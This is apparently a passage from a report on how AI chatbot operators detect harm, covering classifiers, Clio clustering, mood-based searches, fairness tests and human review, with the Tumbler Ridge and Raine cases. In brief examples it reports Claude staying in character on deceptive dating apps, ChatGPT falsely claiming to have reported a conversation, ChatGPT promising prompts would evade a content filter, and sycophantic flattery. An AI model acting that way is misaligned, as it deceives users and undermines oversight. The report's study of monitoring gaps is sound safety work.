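A trained classifier is weakest where it has seen the fewest examples. If most of the examples are in standard English, it may miss a threat in Tagalog, or in English slang that the annotators didn't know. It can also mark a friendly insult in one dialect as abuse. Akpinar and colleagues warn that detectors trained on artificial data can inherit gaps in the range of language that the data cover. Their WildChat test used only English conversations, so it doesn't measure how large such a gap would be in another language.

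An overall score can hide poor detection in one language. If a classifier finds 95% of 900 harmful conversations in English and 45% of 100 in another language, it finds 900 of the 1,000 in total. The operator can truthfully report 90% recall while missing more than half the harmful conversations in the second language. To notice this, the operator would have to measure recall separately in each language, with annotators who speak the language and enough harmful examples for a reliable estimate. Model judges can cover many languages without separate training for each, and OpenAI's judges examine conversations in several. But they aren't necessarily equally accurate in every language, and a translated definition can lose the exceptions that made it work in the original.

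#### Facts outside the text

Software cannot detect some harms from the conversation alone, however capable it is. It cannot reliably distinguish an invented legal precedent from a real one without checking a database of cases. A dose of medicine may be right for most adults but dangerous for a user who has not mentioned her kidney disease.

A carefully defined category can still depend on facts that aren't in the transcript. Microsoft's definition of encouraging privacy violations covers help with secretly tracking another person, but makes an exception for a parent using a device that the child knows about. The user can say that the child knows, but even a judge that follows its instructions perfectly can't check whether this is true. Fowler's testers relied on the same limit. They were adults in no danger who wrote what a suicidal teenager might write, and a monitor that worked well would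 have raised the alarm for them too.

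## Automated analysis across many conversations

Some harms show only when an operator compares many conversations with one another. Even a perfect classifier would miss them if it scored each conversation separately.

### Harms that no single conversation contains

In April 2026 an app studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps that advertised their matches as fully human. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), about three in four of the profiles were Claude, and more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but Claude stayed in character. Much stronger evidence came from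 outside the chats, from the many throwaway accounts and from documents describing how the apps hid features from app-store reviewers.

Spreading the work over many accounts also hides its volume. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using Claude's answers to train their own models without permission. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach through legitimate use. Anthropic was the main victim, but a fraud ring could divide up its requests in the same way.

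Unequal treatment is hard to notice because each answer may be good on its own, and users don't see the answers that others would have received. For example, a chatbot might explain things slightly more simply to users with women's names.

A small deterioration can also go unnoticed when it affects everyone. In a hypothetical example, a model update raises the share of conversations with a harmful answer from 2% to 2.2%. At a million conversations a day, 2,000 more would contain a harmful answer. But someone who has 50 conversations a month would get one extra harmful answer about every ten months, and would have no reason to connect it with the update.

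### How Clio groups conversations

The best-documented tool for this kind of analysis is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described in December 2024. It works in four steps:

1. Summarise. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
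2. Group. Software converts each summary into an embedding and sorts summaries with similar embeddings into groups called clusters.
3. Label. Claude reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. Arrange. Claude sorts the clusters under broader headings, and those under broader ones still. An analyst can start with a few dozen topics and work down to thousands, or look at the clusters on a map coloured by language, growth or share of refusals.

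The grouping step uses an algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses a number of clusters, k, which can run into the thousands. The software places k provisional centres among the embeddings, assigns every summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats until little changes. It is trying to make this total small:

sum over all summaries of ‖x − c‖²,

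where x is a summary's embedding and c is the centre nearest to it.

For example, one user in the public WildChat collection wanted a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio put the request in a cluster of social media captions, within the broader category of social media content, which it placed under digital marketing. Nobody had to define these categories in advance, so Clio can reveal a kind of use that the operator had not thought of. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

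To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. On a similar set covering 18 harmful topics, it assigned 84% correctly. They attribute part of the difference to Claude's evasiveness, which lowered the quality of the harmful test conversations. The topics in both sets averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so these scores are weak evidence of how well Clio would pick out a rare topic.

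Clio has different privacy rules for research and for safety work. In research runs, it discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude removes clusters that still contain private information. Analysts read only the titles, descriptions and totals. Anthropic skips both removal steps when it runs Clio for safety, because they would also hide a small ring of criminals. A few authorised employees can then trace a cluster back to its accounts and read conversations that appear to break the rules. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

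### Spam networks and missed translations

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the tool, reports that in late September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Many of the accounts had asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but coordinating the accounts did, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also grouped accounts that were using one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these groups varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio's summaries of their conversations were still similar.

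These cases are good evidence that clustering can find coordinated abuse that classifiers miss. They don't show how often it does, because Anthropic has no count of the networks that Clio missed. A network that asked for many unrelated things would be harder to find this way, because its conversations would be spread across clusters.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. Claude gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. For each cluster, the team compared the average score with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed pointed to possible mistakes.

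The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also flagged harmless conversations about programming questions related to security, choosing a profile picture, and the combat statistics of creatures in Dungeons & Dragons. They flagged job seekers' requests for help with a CV too, perhaps because a CV is full of personal information and the rules ban tracking people.

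The 31% can't be read as recall, because some of the role-plays in that cluster may have been harmless. Claude may also have refused some of the requests, in which case the classifier missed an attempt and not a harmful answer. A more serious problem is that Tamkin and colleagues checked the classifiers against another model's judgments. They treated Claude's concern scores as the truth because these had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores on 200 conversations. If Claude and the classifiers both give low scores to a cluster of harmful conversations, nobody looks at it again.

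What counts as a miss also depends on the operator's rules. In OpenAI's tests with requests for hateful content, GPT-5.5 scored lower than earlier models. OpenAI traced this to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translation.

### What followed Clio

Anthropic kept using the tool, including for the 1.5 million conversations in *Who's in Charge?*, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. That month the company also published the results of a pilot with outside researchers in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote their own questions and received totals and cluster descriptions for about 250,000 conversations, but could not read the conversations themselves.

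The pilot showed that results depend heavily on how a question is worded. A badly worded question can produce categories that misrepresent the conversations, and this is hard to notice when nobody can check the originals. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read every conversation. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic withdrew the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected a wording error.

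The accompanying guidance, Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), warns that using clusters to study harm can overstate it. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will name a problem even where there was none. The instructions for writing cluster titles make this worse because they slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Agreeing with a user can end up labelled "uncritical sycophancy". The 2024 accuracy figures don't address these errors, since they apply to conversation topics and not to judgments about Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings.

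The size of a cluster is not a reliable measure of how common a topic is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so one topic may split into three the next time. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. To measure prevalence, the company recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, then using clusters to see what each category contains. It also recommends letting Claude answer that there is nothing notable. An operator can therefore use clustering to discover a harm, but should then define it and count the cases that fit the definition.

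Clio has blind spots that careful wording of an operator's questions cannot remove. It needs many similar conversations, so it is no use for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. If one user asks for help with a poisoning, k-means still assigns the summary to some cluster, perhaps one about household chemicals, and that cluster's title describes what the other conversations have in common. Clio also cannot establish intent, because users can lie about their purpose or divide a project among several companies' models. It analyses only conversations, so it could group requests for spam keywords but could not show whether the resulting web pages misled anyone. Tamkin and colleagues also note that Clio cannot prove a behaviour absent, so a run that finds no sign of a harm gives an operator little reason to be less vigilant.

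### Searching for users whose mood worsens

OpenAI's broader search for bad effects on users also groups its findings, but it first selects conversations by the user's reaction. Model judges look through past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). The judge then considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and quotes its evidence. Software groups these diagnoses to find common faults. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

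Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Worsening mood is therefore a useful sign of where to look for violations, but checking only those conversations could miss most of them. For example, if mood worsened in 10% of conversations (an invented figure) and violations were twice as common in those as in the rest, that 10% would contain only about 18% of all violations.

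The judge's ability also matters. OpenAI compared judges on a test set in which human experts had rated the severity of each problem. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity. Most of the improvement in detection came from better recall. Sheahan concludes that even o1, released only about a year earlier, was not capable enough for this work. Problems were more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so precision on live conversations would be lower.

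One of Sheahan's examples shows how much the method depends on users reporting what went wrong. A user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside a spreadsheet, to delete selected data under certain conditions. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant, and it wrote a macro that deleted entire rows without making a backup. The user ran it, then returned, annoyed, to say that all their data was gone. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been hard to detect without this message. If the user had restored the file from a copy without saying so, or had not noticed the loss for a month, the transcript would have contained only a polite request and a working macro.

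The judge is therefore partly detecting complaints that users make in the conversation but never formally file. This helps, because far more people complain to a chatbot than fill in a form. But it shares the main weakness of formal complaints, because it depends on the user being unhappy and still there to say so.

The method may miss wrongdoing that succeeds, because the user stays pleased. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT repeatedly guaranteed that its prompts would get past a content filter, and the user grew frustrated when they failed. If they had worked, there would have been no frustration to detect. A third user wanted help rewriting messages that begged another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because it misattributed the distress in the messages to the user. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", and a scammer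 who wrote more cheerfully might have gone undetected.

Flattery is probably the larger gap. Allan Brooks was excited by his discoveries for most of three weeks, and users in *Who's in Charge?* gave potentially disempowering conversations more thumbs-up than usual. A search for worsening mood would tend to find such people only after they became disillusioned. Sheahan reports that judges found some problems that users appeared not to notice, but a judge looking for a drop in mood has to find one before it can uncover any other problem.

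A user's mood can also be a misleading sign of harm. In the pilot with Claude's data, the Oxford group found that users pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed, and were more positive when it was warm. A chatbot that correctly declines to help someone stalk an ex-partner will probably make that person angry. The second stage of OpenAI's method should clear the chatbot then, and Sheahan stresses that the company does not train its models to improve users' mood. But an operator that used the mood score alone to measure harm would penalise justified refusals and reward flattery. Operators could easily guard against this by sending the same judges a random sample of conversations in which the user seemed content.

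### Changing only the user's name

Researchers can test whether a chatbot treats groups, such as women and men, differently with a paired comparison. They have the model answer the same request twice, changing only the user's name, and compare the two answers. If they instead compared the answers that women and men receive to their own requests, any difference might come from the requests, since women and men may ask for different things.

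Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used about 1.1 million prompts to test six models on 66 common tasks. They varied the user's name, using names that Americans associate with men or women and with four racial or ethnic groups. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, so the set-up resembles ordinary use. To protect privacy, the researchers did not read users' chats and instead had a language model, GPT-4o, compare the answers and report patterns.

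For gender, GPT-4o received the two answers without being told which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. The measure is a net rate:

net rate = (pairs that fit the stereotype − pairs that fit its reverse) / all pairs.

The subtraction is meant to cancel out differences due to chance. Two answers to the same request differ a little even when the name is the same, and some of those differences will look like stereotypes. If the name has no effect, they should fall equally often in both directions. In an invented example, GPT-4o finds 60 pairs in 10,000 that fit a stereotype and 50 that fit the reverse. The net rate is 0.1%, but a gap of 10 could easily be luck. With a million pairs and the same proportions, the gap is 1,000, and luck would typically account for only about 100. The study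 therefore had to be very large to distinguish small effects from luck.

The study found no difference in the overall quality of answers, such as their accuracy. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that when the user's name did change an answer, the change reflected a harmful stereotype less than 1% of the time. Across all answers, the rate of harmful stereotypes was around 0.1%. It was highest for open-ended tasks with long answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst of the six models, had a rate above 2% on requests to write a story. Every newer model stayed below 1% on every task.

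Other differences were in style or content, and not all were unwelcome. For instance, users with female-sounding names more often got stories with female main characters. Some differences were as small as 52% to 48%, which takes thousands of pairs to distinguish from chance.

Of the three channels, only automated comparison can detect this kind of harm. A woman who gets a story about a heroine could not have complained about the difference, because she does not know what ChatGPT would have written for a man. A reviewer reading her conversation would not know either. Even if they had both stories, one pair would not prove that ChatGPT treats men and women differently.

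The figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement of what counts as a harmful stereotype. On public chats that people also rated, its ratings matched theirs more than 90% of the time for gender, but less often for race and ethnicity. It also found fewer racial stereotypes than gender ones, possibly because ChatGPT produced fewer or because GPT-4o was worse at recognising them. The study mainly used English, treated gender as binary, and tested only the effect of the user's name. A user's dialect or the details of their life might affect the answers more.

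### Following a measure over time

OpenAI added the name test to its standard evaluations to track the rate from one model to the next, and still lists the test in the safety documentation for GPT-5.6. Operators can track live traffic in a similar way by drawing a random sample at regular intervals, having a judge score it against a fixed definition, and watching the rate.

Automated analysis can detect smaller changes when it covers more conversations. For example, an update might raise the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 2.2%. If the operator scores 10,000 conversations before the update and 10,000 after it, chance alone typically shifts the difference by about 0.2 percentage points, so the operator couldn't reliably tell the rise from chance. With 250,000 conversations each time, chance typically shifts it by only about 0.04 points, and the rise is clear.

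Detecting a slow drift requires an old baseline as well as a large sample. If the rate rises by 0.02 points a month, an operator that compares each month only with the one before could miss the rise, even with 250,000 conversations. A comparison with the rate a year earlier would show a rise of 0.24 points, six times what chance would typically produce.

A real change in the rate may still have a cause other than the model. The users may be different, as when students return in September, or the operator may have replaced the judge with a newer one that detects more. Sheahan's judges detected known differences between models from the text of conversations alone. They rated GPT-5 less colloquial than GPT-4o but less prone to untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions. This is some evidence that such measures respond to differences between models, although OpenAI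 already knew which differences to expect.

Replaying recorded requests to the old and new models keeps the users constant. OpenAI does something similar before a release, estimating how often a new model produces forbidden content on requests that resemble real traffic. Replays work well for detecting faults in a single answer but less well for flattery and dependence, which develop over many turns, because the user's later messages were replies to the old model. This makes them less suited to detecting changes like the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

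Replacing the judge is easier to correct for. The operator can rescore an old sample with the new judge and see how much the rate changes. But this requires keeping the old conversations, and users may have deleted some of them. If people are more likely to delete conversations that upset or embarrassed them, the remaining sample will make the past look better than it was.

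## Human review of flagged conversations

When software flags a conversation about violence, operators usually have a person judge whether the user is writing a thriller, venting or planning an attack. A person almost always decides whether to call the police.

### From a flag to a decision

At OpenAI, a reviewer who opens a conversation about violence has to decide whether the user broke the company's usage policies, which prohibit threats, harassment, weapons development and other misuse. The reviewer also has to decide whether the user may hurt someone. The answers can differ, because someone close to an attack may write nothing that the policies prohibit.

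In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others go into separate queues, where a small team reads them. The reviewers know the usage policies and can ban accounts. They see flagged messages in context, but they work under confidentiality rules and have limited access to information about the user.

A reviewer who doesn't dismiss a flag can ban the user or escalate the case. After a ban, OpenAI may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal the ban. When a reviewer escalates a case, staff at a second stage rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

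The last step is to tell somebody outside the company, and whom OpenAI tells depends on who is in danger:

| What reviewers find | Whom OpenAI may tell |
|---|---|
| An imminent and credible risk to other people | The police |
| Signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's | The parent, by email, text message or push notification |
| A serious risk that an adult will harm themselves | A person the user has named in advance |

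OpenAI's policy on referring cases to the police has become firmer. In August 2025 it wrote that it "may refer" a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In April 2026 it wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate such a risk. The 2025 statement excluded self-harm cases from police referrals to respect users' privacy.

Trusted Contact is a newer feature for adults at risk of self-harm. *When the Chat Window Watches Back*, a critical essay, describes how it works. Software detects a possible risk and a small team reads the conversation. If they think the risk is serious, they send the contact a short message that leaves out what the user wrote. The essay's objection is that this is surveillance presented as care. The user has to choose the contact first, so the feature doesn't help people who have nobody to name or who don't want anyone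 to know.

Neither of OpenAI's two statements gives the order in which reviewers take the flags. Reading them in order of arrival would be a poor choice, because a day's delay matters far more for a threat than for a spam account. OpenAI could instead rank flags by the type of harm and the classifier's score, but classifiers can underestimate severity. OpenAI said in 2025 that this was the usual reason content it should have blocked got through. In a ranked queue, the same mistake would send a dangerous conversation to the bottom, where a busy team might never reach it.

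Reviewers also can't read everything that might be relevant. At 250 words a minute, Allan Brooks's conversation of more than a million words would take more than 66 hours to read, which is well over a working week. For long conversations, a person or a program has to choose excerpts, and the reviewer's judgement depends on that choice.

### A thousand flags a day

The classifier in the earlier rare-harm calculation flagged 10,089 conversations a day, of which 90 were harmful. Suppose a team can read 1,000 of the flagged conversations a day. At three minutes each, that takes 50 hours, or the work of six or seven people. If the team chooses conversations at random, about nine of the 1,000 will be harmful, so each reviewer will see one or two among some 160 conversations a day. The team will leave about 81 harmful conversations unread.

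Sorting the flagged conversations better would help this team more than adding staff. With the cascade described earlier, in which a model judge checks the classifier's flags, about 580 conversations a day would reach the reviewers, and 81 of them would be harmful. The same six or seven people could read them all in under 30 hours of combined work.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and because harmful conversations are rare, even a low error rate can make false alarms a large share of what they escalate, as it can with software. Suppose they recognise seven of the nine harmful conversations in the random thousand and wrongly escalate 2% of the harmless ones. They would escalate 27 conversations, 20 of them false alarms. A 2% error rate would be good for such difficult judgements, but an operator that called the police about every escalated case would be wrong three times in four. This is a strong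 reason to have a second stage.

A small shortfall in review capacity can cause a growing delay. If 1,100 flags arrive each day and the team reads 1,000 in order of arrival, it will be 3,000 flags behind after 30 days, and each new flag will wait three days. Hiring just enough reviewers to keep pace would stop the backlog from growing, but new flags would still wait about three days until the team cleared it.

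The shortfall at OpenAI appears to be much larger. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A woman the article calls Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

The number of users involved makes this account plausible. With 900 million weekly users, OpenAI's estimate of how many show signs of suicidal planning comes to more than 1.35 million people a week, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). One three-minute review for each of them would take about 67,500 hours a week, the work of nearly 1,700 full-time reviewers. A small team can read only a fraction of these conversations, so most of these users get no response except the chatbot's.

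### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar of British Columbia, Canada, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account. According to one of the lawsuits that followed, described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning".

Human reviewers disagreed about the case. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the posts. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company, on the grounds that the activity did not amount to a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical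 harm to others".

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the secondary school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, where she killed five students and a teacher before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

Sixteen days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She confirms that software detected the account and that people then considered a ban and a referral to the police. She writes that, "based on what we could see at that time", they did not identify credible and imminent planning. She quotes nothing from the conversations, so readers of the letter cannot judge whether the decision was reasonable.

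#### Two accounts, two different failures

Detection worked for the first account. The software flagged it, the reviewers saw it, and at least some of them understood what it might mean, so a better classifier would not have changed the outcome. If OpenAI failed here, it was because the threshold for calling the police was too high or because the managers applied it wrongly.

OpenAI has a system that looks for banned users who come back, but it missed the second account that Van Rootselaar opened. O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the police had released the attacker's name, and then shared the account with them. Nobody reviewed what she wrote there with the knowledge that OpenAI had already banned her for violence.

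The ban may even have made the second failure more likely, because closing an account also stops the operator from seeing what the user does there. If an operator bans a potentially violent user and tells no one, its tool is no longer involved, but the danger remains.

#### What OpenAI changed

Some of the changes came before the shooting. O'Leary writes that "several months ago" OpenAI worked with mental health, behavioural and police experts to refine its criteria for referrals. Reviewers no longer need to find a target, a means and a time in a conversation to treat the risk as imminent. Under the new criteria, she writes, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

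If OpenAI loosened its criteria months before February 2026, it could have gone back over the cases that reviewers had closed under the old ones, but the letter does not address whether anyone did. The new criteria protect people only from users whose cases someone reviews after the change. Rereading a year of violence bans would be a limited task, since reviewers have already separated them from the false alarms.

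The letter also promises a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, referrals to local support services, and periodic checks of the thresholds in the software that looks for violence. Only the promises about referrals and police contact concern the decision that went wrong in June. Better detection addresses the second account.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". By September there were 37 lawsuits in California alleging that the company had failed to act on warnings, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026).

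#### Would a lower threshold have been better?

Eby also said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. OpenAI could have told the police, but nobody knows what they would have done with the report or whether it would still have mattered eight months later. Police investigators who already had Van Rootselaar's name might also have found evidence that OpenAI's reviewers would not see in a ChatGPT transcript. The Decoder mentions that she had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox.

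The argument against a low threshold is that many users write similar things and never hurt anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 accounts a year look as alarming as this one and that two of the users go on to attack someone. Referring every account would alert the police to both attackers and to 1,998 other people, some of them teenagers. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson PC, a law firm that is suing the company, reports a worry that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced.

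An unnecessary police visit is a much smaller harm than a murder, so a referral policy could be right even if nearly all its referrals were false alarms. Whether a given policy is right depends on the actual numbers, which an operator could estimate by counting how many accounts met the old and new criteria and asking the police what came of the referrals.

### The flags in the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, they allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm but did not intervene.

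The complaint alleges that the software flagged 181 of the messages with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint also alleges that none of the flags stopped a conversation or sent one to a human reviewer.

If these figures are right, the choice of threshold does not explain the lack of a response. Even an operator that ignored every score below 90% would have had 23 flagged messages from one teenager. The rise in flags over four months is more informative still, because it is a pattern across the whole account. A rule that compared each account's monthly flag count with the previous month's would have detected it.

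How useful such a rule would be depends on how many other users show the same pattern, which can't be determined from the complaint. More than a million people a week express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, so tens of thousands of accounts could have rising flags. If an operator can't have people read them all, it can still start with the minors whose flags are rising fastest.

OpenAI first said that it was "deeply saddened" and that ChatGPT includes safeguards, according to a press report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In its formal answer to the court in November 2025, the company denied responsibility for the death. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

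Both sides could be right about the facts. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, and the number of recommendations is little help in judging whether anyone should have stepped in. If anything, it suggests that the system repeatedly detected the danger.

OpenAI's August 2025 statement, published in the same week as the lawsuit, helps explain the gap. It describes human review of threats against other people but mentions none for self-harm. For self-harm, the safeguards were the chatbot's own replies, crisis helplines and automatic blocking of some answers. The response to a suicidal user therefore depended mainly on the model he was already talking to, even though its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

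If the Raine family's account is correct, OpenAI's process failed at different points in the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases. Reviewers read and argued over the posts from Van Rootselaar's first account, but allegedly no reviewer saw Adam Raine's messages. Parental alerts, introduced in autumn 2025, and Trusted Contact, introduced in 2026, both have a person review a flag before OpenAI responds.

### What people notice that software misses

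People are better than classifiers at following a lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts. The investigators then found a supposed institute in Israel, a website full of copied and misattributed academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. Most of this lay outside ChatGPT. A classifier that scored the original requests could not have looked at the website, and the requests for posts might well have seemed ordinary.

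People can also notice problems they were not looking for. Adler read Brooks's transcript and found that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to have reported the conversation. None of the classifiers he ran had a category for false statements about the product's own features. Once someone has noticed such a fault, a model judge can easily search for more examples.

Whether human reviewers notice harm depends on what the operator asks them to read. According to Khaleej Times, OpenAI investigators missed delusional conversations while searching for other things, though they could presumably recognise a user in distress as well as anyone else. Reviewers of flagged conversations can likewise miss harms that the flags don't cover, unless they also read random samples.

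OpenAI also has people who read a wider range of conversations, but for a different purpose. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked internal documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models. A reader who judges answers for quality may come across a user whom the chatbot is misleading, in a conversation that no safety software has flagged. These readers could be a useful extra source of warnings if they had a simple way to report such cases and someone on the safety side to receive the reports.

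It is harder to assess how well reviewers judge intent. Some of the employees who read Van Rootselaar's posts drew the right conclusion, but the public knows about their judgement because of what happened later. Cases where employees were just as worried about a user who turned out to be harmless don't become public. To measure reviewers' accuracy, an operator would need to record their predictions and compare them with what the users went on to do, which it can rarely find out.

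### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers commonly disagree, even when they are experts. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's answers in serious mental health conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

Part of any agreement is luck. Two people who toss coins to decide between "desirable" and "undesirable" will agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

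kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement among the clinicians was 50%, their kappa was between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate agreement.

Correcting for chance agreement matters even more when harm is rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 flagged conversations and each marks ten as dangerous, but only five of these are the same. They agree on 990 conversations, or 99%, yet each rejects half of the cases that the other would escalate. Chance alone would produce 98% agreement, because both call nearly everything harmless, and kappa is only about 0.5. So even when an operator reports 99% agreement, its decisions on dangerous cases may depend heavily on which reviewer gets them.

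More precise instructions can raise agreement among reviewers, but they don't always improve decisions. Most reviewers would agree on whether a user has named a target, a means and a time, but OpenAI gave up a similar standard because dangerous users may not mention all three. The looser criteria leave more to judgement, so they will probably produce more disagreement. Having two people read each serious case independently, with a third to settle differences, is a better remedy than a precise rule that can miss dangerous users.

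### Rare targets and tired readers

People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. They had got used to answering "no" and stopped searching sooner.

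Some of those misses happened because people pressed the wrong key by accident. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that most of the effect disappeared in a similar task when people could take back their last answer. But in later experiments with simulated airport luggage, people still missed many targets even when they could correct themselves, and the effect also appears among professionals at work. In a 2013 study, Karla Evans and colleagues added mammograms with known results to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a set where half showed cancer.

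A review queue with nine harmful conversations in 1,000 has about the same prevalence as Wolfe's hardest condition. If moderators were affected to the same degree, they would miss two or three of the nine. But people in these experiments searched images for a small object, while moderators read text that software has already marked as suspicious. In a 2018 experiment by Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock that was closer to moderation, people sorting email were worse at detecting malicious messages when these were rarer. The effect is therefore likely in moderation, but the experiment doesn't show how large it would be for people who read chatbot conversations all day.

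Other evidence suggests that rarity can have the opposite effect. David Levari and colleagues reported in 2018 that when threatening faces became rare, volunteers began to call neutral faces threatening. In another of their experiments, as clearly unethical research proposals became less common, participants began to reject ambiguous ones that they had earlier accepted. Reviewers who rarely see dangerous conversations might therefore miss them through haste, or lower their threshold for harm and escalate harmless ones.

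An operator can find out which is happening by adding conversations with known answers to the queue. Airports do this with security staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The test conversations show how much each reviewer misses. They also make the targets less rare, which should reduce the misses that rarity causes. But reviewers spend some time reading tests instead of real conversations, and the operator has to make sure no one reports a test to the police.

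Fatigue adds to the problem. Norman Mackworth, who studied the attention of British radar operators in the 1940s, found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within the first half-hour. Reviewing conversations is a more active task than watching a radar screen, but reviewers' shifts are much longer than half an hour.

#### The strain of the work

Reviewers miss things when they are bored, and the material they find can harm them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 11,000 people. In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. They were suing the company and its contractor, so they are not a representative sample of moderators in general.

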